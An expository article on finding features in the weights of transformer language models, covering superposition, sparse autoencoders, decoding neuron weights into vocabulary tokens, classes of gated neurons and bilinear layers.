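# Finding features in the weights of neural networks

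## What weights, activations and features are

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. When the network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms how a network gets from input to output. Much of their work is a search for features, which are properties of the input or output that the network represents or computes, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a curve.

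Most of that search takes place in the activations, but a smaller line of work looks in the weights. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains the appeal of the weights by comparing a network to a large compiled computer program. The weights are like the program's machine instructions, and the activations are like the values in its registers during one run.

### One token's path through a transformer

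Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. Suppose the latest token is "Barack". The model looks up that token's vector in its first weight matrix, the embedding. This is the starting value of a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding or LM head turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A high score for "Obama" makes "Obama" a likely next token.

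*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out what follows from the fact that layers only add to the residual stream. Without any layers, the model reduces to the product of the unembedding and the embedding, $W_U W_E$, a table with one number for every pair of tokens. At best, this table approximates how often one token follows another. The same product is present in models with many layers, where it seems to help with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Researchers can inspect the table without running the model on any text.

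Between the embedding and the unembedding, attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws on. The value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and what it adds to the residual stream at the current token.

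An MLP works on each position separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the plain version, which is one matrix, then a nonlinear function, then a second matrix. Many current language models use a gated version with three matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

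Here $x$ is the residual stream (after a rescaling that does not matter for now), and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The formula is easier to follow one neuron at a time, a neuron being one hidden unit of the MLP. Neuron $j$ has a row $g_j$ of the gate, a row $u_j$ of the up-projection and a column $d_j$ of the down-projection:

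$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

The gate and the up-projection read from the residual stream, meaning that each takes a dot product with it, and the down-projection writes to it, meaning that it adds a vector. The three vectors are weights, and the number $a_j$ is an activation. Since $u_j \cdot x$ can have either sign, $a_j$ can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its writing vector instead of adding it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 458,752 such neurons, with 14,336 in each of 32 layers (Davies, 2025, *Flash Interpretability*).

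A neuron's three vectors all have the same dimension as the residual stream, so we can compare them across layers. For instance, the product $d_j \cdot u_k$ measures how strongly the up-projection of a later neuron $k$ picks up what neuron $j$ wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they connect layers that have no matrix directly between them.

### Rank-one matrices

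The simplest matrix that can read and write is a rank-one matrix, $uv^\top$. Multiplying it by $x$ gives $u\,(v \cdot x)$, so the matrix reads how much of the direction $v$ is in $x$ and writes that amount along $u$. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, which makes them a natural unit for taking a network apart.

The sum is not unique. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be written as $e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$, with $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$, or as $aa^\top + bb^\top$, with $a = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two sums give different accounts of what the matrix reads, and nothing in its four entries favours either account. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms that the model uses.

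### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Reading weights would be fairly easy if every neuron stood for one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seem to stand for one feature, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several different features is called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually.

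The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in very small networks. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must carry three features. It can place them in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

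The reading for a feature is the dot product of the layer's activations with the feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative. When only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are present, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the right features but at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only for sparse features, which rarely occur together. It also makes the first neuron polysemantic, because the first coordinate is non-zero for all three features, even though each feature has its own direction.

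Like the toy networks, real networks often have both clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses much less confidence that the toy networks' neat geometry also appears in real ones.

Superposition affects the weights too. A virtual weight between two features is a dot product in a space with more features than dimensions, so it will rarely be exactly zero even when the features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these "interference weights" as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example. A later note from the same research programme at Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found them in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never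 follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's predictions raised its loss by only 0.01 nats.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing connections in the weights with the circuits active on a given prompt. The tokens with the strongest weight connections to one feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but they had nothing to do with when the feature fired. It was actually triggered by an upstream feature, to which it also had an extremely strong weight connection. So large weights are often informative, but you can't tell which of them matter from their size alone.

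### How researchers find features in activations

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers run a model on a large body of text, record the activation vectors $h$ at one place in the network, and train a small second network to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the basic form,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

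where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature direction, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. To find out what a feature means, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which $z_i$ is largest. Because the dictionary can have many more entries than $h$ has dimensions, an SAE can in principle pull apart features in superposition.

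A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that its features stand in for the layer's computation. Each unit reads along one direction and writes along another, much like a rank-one matrix that can be switched on or off. Cao and colleagues therefore argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, a family of methods for splitting a network's weights into simple components. The distinction between activation-based and weight-based methods is not sharp.

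### Complaints about activations

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) argues that such dictionaries describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or how they affect later computation. Researchers can use gradients to estimate the links between features, but there are only weak guarantees that those estimates will hold on new inputs.

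A second complaint is that activations reflect the structure of the data as well as the model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. For example, a network might take two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treat them as unrelated, while every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and an SAE will use part of its dictionary to represent it, even though no computation in the network uses it. According to the post, the features an SAE finds also depend heavily on its training dataset. The finding in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) supports the same complaint, because it means that a good score on these metrics is not much evidence that a feature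 reflects something the network learned.

Larger dictionaries also tend to break one broad feature into many narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In a hypothetical example from the Apollo post, activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 entries may divide the curve into 500 short segments, while the later layers use a coarser set of 100 directions that is finer only at a few crucial places. The activations do not show which division the model uses. SAEs trained on the first layer's input in GPT-2 small do find such a set of segments, along a curve that encodes a token's position in the text. Sparsity can also combine separate features. If later layers read colour and shape separately, a four-entry dictionary will still tend to learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because each input then needs only one active entry instead of two.

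The most direct argument for looking for features in weights comes from a layer of ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters to the rest of the network, and it is unlikely to stand out in the activations. It is plainly visible in the output weights, which project the activations onto that direction alone.

None of this settles the matter, and the authors said in the discussion below the post that they had no knockdown argument. Several readers replied that one can check a feature by changing it and watching the output, and that "red square" is a useful thing to find even if the network handles red and square separately. Another reader argued that no matter how well someone understands the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, they cannot tell whether it is safe until they know what A and B are. The number of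 weights is also a problem, since a network has far more of them than it has activations at any one layer.

### From weights to activations and back

Weight-reading is the older approach. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors out of simpler ones, and found strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. Voss and colleagues stressed that weights between hidden layers mean little until we know what the neurons at both ends represent. The 2021 transformer framework applied weight-reading to language models, but only to those with at most two layers and no MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness. From 2023 SAEs shifted most of the attention to activations. Pearce and colleagues returned to MLP weights in 2024, Davies followed in January 2025, and parameter decomposition developed over 2025 and 2026. Another recent approach is to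 train models so that most of their weights are exactly zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies such models and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually.

### Three kinds of weight-based method

Weight-based methods differ in how much data they need, and some run no data through the network. Davies multiplies a neuron's up-projection weights by the unembedding and looks at which tokens score highest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes applying the same operation to a neuron's writing weights to see which tokens the neuron promotes. *Weight Oracles* (2026) instead trains language models to interpret the weights of other networks. It cites a 2020 result that statistics of the weights predict a trained network's performance almost perfectly ($R^2 \geq 0.98$), so weights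 can be informative even when the network isn't run.

Other methods start from output features chosen beforehand. Pearce and colleagues study bilinear layers, which are gated MLPs without the nonlinear function. For any chosen output direction, they can calculate exactly which input directions drive it. The analysis still needs no data if the output direction comes from the unembedding, but if it comes from an SAE, the result depends on the SAE's dataset. When no features are available, they extract the most important output directions from the weights themselves, which they tried on a model that classifies handwritten digits.

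Parameter decomposition splits up the weights but uses data to decide how. The main versions require the rank-one pieces to add up to the original matrix, and favor the split that lets the network process each input with the fewest pieces. Data help because the same matrix can be split in several ways. The identity matrix from earlier equals both $aa^\top + bb^\top$ and $e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$. If every input lies along either $a$ or $b$, the first split needs one piece per input and the second always needs both, so the method favors the first. It would favor the second if the inputs lay along $e_1$ or $e_2$. Because the result can change with the data, interpreting a decomposition of this kind requires knowing what text was used to produce it.

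## Decoding a neuron's weights into words

The unembedding has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction in the residual stream. A neuron's up-projection row lies in the same space, so we can check which tokens it points towards. *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (Davies, 2025), an early version of *Flash Interpretability*, did this for every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

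For neuron $j$, the method takes the dot product of the up-projection row $u_j$ with every token's row $w_t$. The softmax function then turns the results into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot u_j, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The token with the largest $p_t$ is the neuron's decoded word. $p_t$ only measures how well token $t$ lines up with the neuron's weights compared with the other tokens. It is not a prediction of the next token, because the model does not process any text during decoding.

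To find a neuron that specialises in a particular word, Davies divides the word's $p_t$ by the average $p_t$ of the neuron's top 100 tokens. Elsewhere the paper says "sum" instead of "average", but the ranking of neurons is the same because using the average only makes every score 100 times larger. Either way, the softmax denominator cancels, so the score depends only on how far the word stands out from the neuron's other top tokens. A neuron scores higher for "dog" when "dog" is well ahead of the next 99 tokens than when all 100 are nearly equal.

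### Earlier projections into the vocabulary

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the unembedding to a transformer's residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions are often nonsense in the early layers but close to the final prediction by the middle layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for locating and editing knowledge in transformers, describes the same operation for any vector in the residual stream.

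The logit lens works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, its results can be hard to interpret, which the paper attributes to "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. If an early layer represents dogs along a different direction from the one in the unembedding, then decoding an early neuron's weights with the unembedding will give the wrong words.

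*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) decoded weights instead of activations, but these were writing weights. A neuron adds $a_j d_j$ to the residual stream, and the unembedding is linear, so the neuron directly changes the score of token $t$ by $a_j\,(w_t \cdot d_j)$. The factor $w_t \cdot d_j$ is the same for every input, while $a_j$ depends on the input, and its sign determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the token. One writing vector in GPT-2 had "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens.

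A neuron does not add its reading weights to the residual stream, so decoding them into words needs a different argument. Before Davies, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) decoded both the reading and writing weights of GPT-2's neurons in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They treat the residual stream as a sum of vectors that stand for concepts. If a neuron's reading vector has a large dot product with the vector for "dog", the neuron should respond when that vector is part of the sum. This is easier in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices, so a token's embedding direction can differ from its unembedding direction.

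Dar and colleagues also looked for an exact version of the argument. Any dot product in the residual stream equals a dot product between two long lists of token scores, as long as one list is computed with a right inverse of the embedding matrix instead of the matrix itself. This identity holds for complete lists, but in practice people read only the top few of the 50,000 entries. In a test on random vectors, they kept the 1,000 largest entries of each list and compared the results with the true dot products. The similarity was 0.10 with the standard inverse (the pseudo-inverse) and 0.83 with plain multiplication by the embedding matrix. Plain multiplication is therefore an approximation that suits short lists of top tokens.

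They also searched for neurons by topic. For instance, they averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked neurons by their dot product with the average. Davies uses a much larger model with gated neurons, adds a score for single words, and tries to confirm the words by changing the neurons' activations.

### The "dog" and "California" neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so decoding all 458,752 neurons requires roughly 59 billion dot products. Davies reports that this takes less than 15 minutes without parallel processing. The search for "dog" led to neuron 1,442 in layer 26, and the search for "California" led to neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer.

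Davies then clamped these neurons, overwriting each one's activation with a fixed number whatever the input, and varied that number from −500 to 500. Clamping changed the probability of the neuron's word in the output, although the California neuron made its token more likely at negative values. The experiments also covered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version fine-tuned to act as an assistant. With the dog neuron clamped at 145, the model always talked about dogs when asked about its favourite animal.

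These results support the decoding only indirectly. The decoded words come from the reading weights, but a clamp overrides those weights, so only the writing weights determine its effect. The experiment shows that neuron 1,442 can write "dog". Testing whether it responds to dogs would require comparing its activations on texts with and without dogs. Clamp values like 500 are also probably far outside the neuron's normal range.

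Fine-tuning left the top token unchanged in 75.4% of the up-projection neurons. This is useful to anyone who wants to reuse a list of decoded neurons on a fine-tuned model. It is weak evidence that the words are right, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so even a poor decoding method would give similar answers before and after.

The main omission is that Davies does not estimate how many of the 458,752 decoded words describe their neurons correctly. An estimate is needed because a softmax has a top token even for a random vector. Geva and colleagues ran a test of this kind on writing weights. They sampled ten vectors from each layer of GPT-2 and gave the top 30 tokens of each to graduate students, who looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. The students connected 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean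 and spread. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. People clearly find more patterns in real weights than in noise, but they also find a fair number in noise. The annotators worked without any context and spent 8.5 minutes on each vector, and the researchers think they missed some patterns.

The vocabulary also limits which concepts the search can cover. The search works for a common word like "wizard", but "Dumbledore" has its own row only if the tokenizer keeps the name whole. Otherwise one has to search for a fragment of the name or a broader word such as "wizard", which may find a neuron for wizards in general rather than one for Dumbledore. Polysemantic neurons are another difficulty because one list of tokens may mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for several directions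 near a neuron's weight vector, each of which aligns strongly with a few tokens.

### A toy neuron

For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and a neuron has the up-projection row $u = (2, 0, 1)$. The table gives the dot product of $u$ with each token's vector, followed by the softmax for $u$, $-u$ and $2u$.

| Token | Unembedding row | Dot product with $u$ | Softmax for $u$ | Softmax for $-u$ | Softmax for $2u$ |
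|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| puppy | (0.9, 0, 0.4) | 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| car | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| the | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The decoded word is "puppy", and "dog" scores almost as high. The top word alone gives a narrower idea of the neuron than the top two together. The last two columns matter more, because a gated network can store the same neuron as $u$, $-u$ or $2u$.

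The neuron contributes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $g$ is its gate row and $d$ its down-projection column. If we flip the signs of both $u$ and $d$, the minus signs cancel and the contribution stays the same for every input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out this symmetry in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. But the flip changes the decoded word from "puppy" to "the". Two networks with identical outputs on all possible text can therefore have different decoded words, and nothing about their behaviour makes either word more correct.

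Doubling $u$ and halving $d$ also leaves the contribution unchanged, but raises the softmax for "puppy" from 0.51 to 0.59. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the score Davies uses to compare neurons changes. In a toy version of this score, which divides by the sum of the top two tokens instead of the top 100, "puppy" goes from 0.55 to 0.60. Rescaling can therefore move a neuron up the ranking without changing what the neuron does.

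Printing both ends of the token list helps with the sign problem, since the tokens at the bottom for $u$ are those at the top for $-u$. Multiplying $u$ by the length of $d$ before decoding fixes the scale problem, since doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the product. The scale may also be less arbitrary in trained networks than the algebra allows, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes $u$ and $d$ towards equal lengths. Weight decay has no effect on their signs.

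Negating or rescaling the gate row changes the neuron's output in a way that negating or rescaling its other weights cannot undo, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(2z)$ is not $2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$. Decoding the gate row therefore gives a list of tokens with a definite sign and scale.

### What the symmetry explains about California

The sign symmetry may partly explain why the California neuron promotes its word at negative activations. A ReLU neuron could not do this because its activations are never negative, but for a gated neuron, negative activations are as normal as positive ones.

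This can't be the full explanation. Flipping the signs of $u$ and $d$ would make positive clamping raise "California", but it would also move "California" from the top of the decoded list to the bottom. If the clamp acts on the complete activation $a_j$, the neuron's reading and writing weights have opposite signs on "California" with or without the flip. Such a neuron makes "California" less likely when the residual stream already points towards it and the gate is open. The dog neuron's weights have the same sign on "dog", so it would strengthen an existing prediction of "dog".

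The gate is another possible explanation. Davies does not discuss it or say whether the clamp comes before or after it. If the clamp comes before, it replaces $u \cdot x$, and the result is still multiplied by $\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)$, which can fall to about −0.28. A clamp at −500 could then add the writing vector, multiplied by up to about 139, instead of subtracting it. The dot product of the neuron's writing vector with the row for "California" would help decide between the two explanations, since a negative value would support the first and a positive value the second.

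The gate also affects how to interpret a decoded word. If the toy neuron has the gate row $g = (0, 3, 0)$, which points towards "car", its activation is zero on the input $(1, 0, 0)$, which is purely "dog", because $g \cdot x$ is zero. On $(1, 1, 0)$, a mixture of "dog" and "car", the activation is about 5.7. Decoding the up-projection alone would suggest that the neuron responds to puppies and dogs, but it responds to "dog" only when the input also contains "car".

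Davies does not discuss the normalisation layers either. Before each MLP, Llama rescales the residual stream to a standard size and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned constant. Dar and colleagues ignore normalisation because the rescaling only changes the vector's length, but the learned constants can change its direction. If the constant for the third coordinate of the toy model were 0.1 and the others were 1, the neuron would in effect read along $(2, 0, 0.1)$, and "dog" would overtake "puppy" by 2 to 1.84. Llama applies a second set of constants just before the unembedding. How much either set matters in practice has to be tested. Geva and colleagues checked that their findings on writing weights held with normalisation included, and a similar check should be easy for Llama's up-projection.

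### Comparing a neuron's three weight vectors

If the up-projection is ambiguous on its own, it makes sense to compare it with the gate and the writing weights. Gerstner and Schütze do this with cosine similarities, which equal 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rescaling the vectors does not change their cosine. The cosine between $u$ and $d$ also stays the same if both change sign, so it reflects what the neuron does rather than how the network stores it. The same change flips the sign of the cosine between $g$ and $d$, so Gerstner and Schütze use only its absolute value.

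A cosine counts as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes. The last column of the table shows how the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, divide among them.

| Class | Cosine of $u$ and $d$ | Size of the cosine of $g$ and $d$ | What a typical neuron does | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | Strengthens the direction it detects | 0.07% |
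| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | Strengthens the direction of $u$ if the gate is open | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | Weakens the direction of $u$ if the gate is open | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | Writes along the direction of $g$, by an amount that depends on $u$ | 6.8% |
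| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | Writes something other than what it detects | 54.6% |

The researchers call 0.5 a permissive cutoff because their ideal cases have cosines close to 1 or −1. But two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so the relation between reading and writing in more than a third of the neurons can't be a coincidence.

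Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B, their representative case, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also detect, and the share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few in the last layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $u$ and $d$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers.

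The California neuron, in the last layer of one of these models, would fit this trend if its reading and writing weights have opposite signs on the token. Older models without gates behave differently. Gerstner and Schütze cite earlier work on GPT-2 which found that depletion neurons appear mostly in its earlier layers.

They interpret enrichment neurons in the early and middle layers as adding information related to what is already in the residual stream. The cosines are almost never close to 1, so these neurons don't simply copy. A neuron that detects "Ireland" might write "Dublin". Depletion neurons would later remove attributes that the prediction does not need. Both ideas are still hypotheses, and the ablation experiments that would test them were left for future work.

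### Six neurons in detail

To see what the classes mean in practice, Gerstner and Schütze picked one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B, decoded its three weight vectors, and searched 20 million tokens of training text for the places where it was most active. Neuron 4,737 of layer 28, an enrichment neuron, reads and writes "review". It is most active where a review is about to start, such as on the line break after the description of an e-book. A conditional enrichment neuron in the same layer promotes "well" and activates most strongly on "Oh", just before ", well".

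Other neurons would be hard to understand from one vector. Neuron 10,972 of layer 30 has "when" as the top token of its up-projection, with "timing" and "dates" at the opposite end of the list. Its writing vector points away from "when". Its largest activation is negative and occurs when the residual stream points towards time-related words and away from "when". The neuron then promotes "when". Someone who decoded only the up-projection would label it a "when" neuron and miss this behaviour. The California neuron also promotes the top token of its reading weights when its activation is negative. It may work in a similar way, but checking this would require its gate and its activations on real text.

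A conditional depletion neuron in layer 29 promotes "these" where the model predicts words like "today" or "nowadays" and "these" is absent. For example, a sentence about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat" could continue with "these days". An orthogonal output neuron from the same layer reads "here" and "therein", writes "there", and is most active on "here or". In both cases, the words the neuron reads differ from the word it writes but help to predict it.

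The depletion neuron, number 9,634 of layer 31, is the most awkward of the six. Judging by its weights, it seems to remove "again" from the residual stream. Many of its strongest positive activations are on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", which is consistent with this. But when "again" is a plausible continuation, as after "once", the gate is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces "again". The common simplification of treating SiLU as zero for negative inputs would hide this behaviour.

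Several of the six also show what the researchers call double checking, where the gate and the up-projection are fairly different vectors that both indicate the same concept. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with $(1,1)$. A neuron that uses $(1,0)$ as both the gate and the up-projection is active on half of all directions. With $(1,0)$ as the gate and $(0,1)$ as the up-projection, it has a strong positive activation only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of all directions. Double checking therefore makes the neuron more selective. It is also a reason to decode the gate, because a label is more credible when both lists point to the same concept than when it rests on the up-projection alone.

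These six examples are far from typical. The researchers chose neurons whose writing vectors stand out sharply in the vocabulary, and only about 0.5% of OLMo-7B's neurons met their strict threshold. All six are in the last few layers, and the researchers concede that critics could accuse them of cherry-picking.

For early layers, the unembedding may be the wrong matrix for decoding weights. In some less systematic case studies, Gerstner and Schütze also decoded weights with the input embedding. One neuron in layer 4 is active on "Egypt", and all three of its weight vectors have "Egypt" among their top tokens in the input embedding. Another neuron is active on "Thailand", and its gate and writing vectors both decode to "Thailand" with the input embedding. Anyone decoding all of Llama's neurons could use both matrices and see in which layers the results differ.

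### Neurons that respond to context

Even with the right matrix, vocabulary projection compares a neuron with one token at a time. Some neurons respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its topic or dialect, and attention must gather evidence of that property from many positions. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, using the weights and a single piece of text.

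The difficulty is that attention depends on the entire input. In the first layer, the share of attention that a head gives to the token $x_i$ at position $i$ is approximately

$$A_i = \frac{\pi_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, c(x_k)},$$

where $\pi_i$ depends on the position and $c(x_i)$ on the token. (Both also depend on the current token, which the analysis holds fixed.) The weights determine the numerator for every token in the vocabulary. Only the denominator requires knowing the rest of the text.

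The denominator is a weighted average of $c$ over the preceding tokens, and Gibson noticed that it hardly varies for some heads. If a head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens and no token has an extreme value of $c$, the fluctuations largely cancel. If tokens were independent, an average over 500 equally weighted tokens would fluctuate a tenth as much as an average over five. Tokens in real text are not independent, but in measurements on 1,000 web texts, the denominators of six heads stayed reasonably close to a typical value.

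It is therefore enough to measure these denominators once, on an ordinary "calibration text", and treat them as constants. What the six heads add to a neuron's input then becomes a sum over the preceding tokens:

$$\sum_i \pi_i\, r_j(x_i)$$

The number $r_j(t)$ measures how much an occurrence of token $t$ pushes neuron $j$ up or down. It combines the token's embedding, the heads' weights, the neuron's reading weights and the fixed denominators. The tokens with the largest and smallest $r_j(t)$ describe the neuron much as a decoded word list does, but here the path runs from the input tokens through attention to the neuron.

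The top of the list for neuron 704 includes "favour", "colour", "isation", "whilst", "£" and "BBC", and the bottom includes "color", "favor", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron separates Commonwealth English from American English, a distinction for which there is no single token. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so searching that text for its top examples could not have revealed this distinction. Other lists relate to astronomy, religion, programming and medical research.

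The approximation is fairly accurate. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and actual contributions of the six heads was 0.95, and the estimate left about 14% of the variance unexplained. These figures measure only the heads' contribution to a neuron's input, not whether "Commonwealth English" is the right label or how much the neuron's activation depends on other heads. Most of the labels were written by DeepSeek R1, a language model that was told to leave out neurons with too many odd tokens, so the published list makes the neurons look more coherent than they are.

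Errors are larger on unusual text. Some of the six heads attend strongly to very common words such as "the" and "of", so their denominators shift when a text has unusually many or few of these words. This makes the method underestimate the input to a religion neuron on passages from the Bible. A calibration text from the same domain should reduce these errors.

A harder limit is that the derivation covers only the first layer, where the input to each head is only a token and its position. It also relies on separating the effect of position from the effect of the token, which works for GPT-2 because it adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama 3.1 instead rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so a head may attend more to one token than another at some distances and less at others. Gibson looked briefly at models of this type and could not rule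 out that their heads do this, so it is unclear whether the same approach would find context-sensitive neurons in the model that Davies decoded.

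## Bilinear layers, whose weights can be analysed exactly

A word list decoded from a neuron's up-projection leaves out the gate, which can decide whether the neuron does anything at all. Pearce and colleagues get around this by training networks with bilinear layers, whose gate has no nonlinear function. The hidden layer then computes

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $W$ is the up-projection and $V$ is the gate. The layer is still nonlinear, because it multiplies two readings of the same input, but linear algebra can handle such products exactly.

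### What the nonlinear function hides

If a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 when $x_2 = 0$ but does nothing when $x_2 = 5$. The weight on $x_1$ is 1 in both cases, so we cannot determine the effect of $x_1$ from the weight alone. As *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes, a whole layer of such neurons divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. The effect of a weight therefore depends on which region the input is in.

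The trouble gets worse when we add up neurons. Suppose we want to know how much an MLP writes along some output direction $r$, such as the unembedding row for "dog". Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ for neuron $a$, let $d_a$ be its writing vector, and let $c_a = r \cdot d_a$. In an ordinary gated MLP, the answer is

$$\sum_a c_a\, (w_a \cdot x)\, \mathrm{SiLU}(v_a \cdot x).$$

Every neuron bends its own gate reading separately, so the terms do not merge. In Llama 3.1 8B, an exact account of one output direction of one layer has to keep track of 14,336 of them. Without the SiLU they collapse into a single matrix:

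$$\sum_a c_a\, (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

$Q$ is the interaction matrix for the direction $r$. It has one row and one column for each input dimension, however many neurons the layer has, and the entry $Q_{ij}$ is the weight on the product $x_i x_j$. Stacking the interaction matrices for all the output coordinates gives a three-dimensional array, the bilinear tensor, which describes the layer completely.

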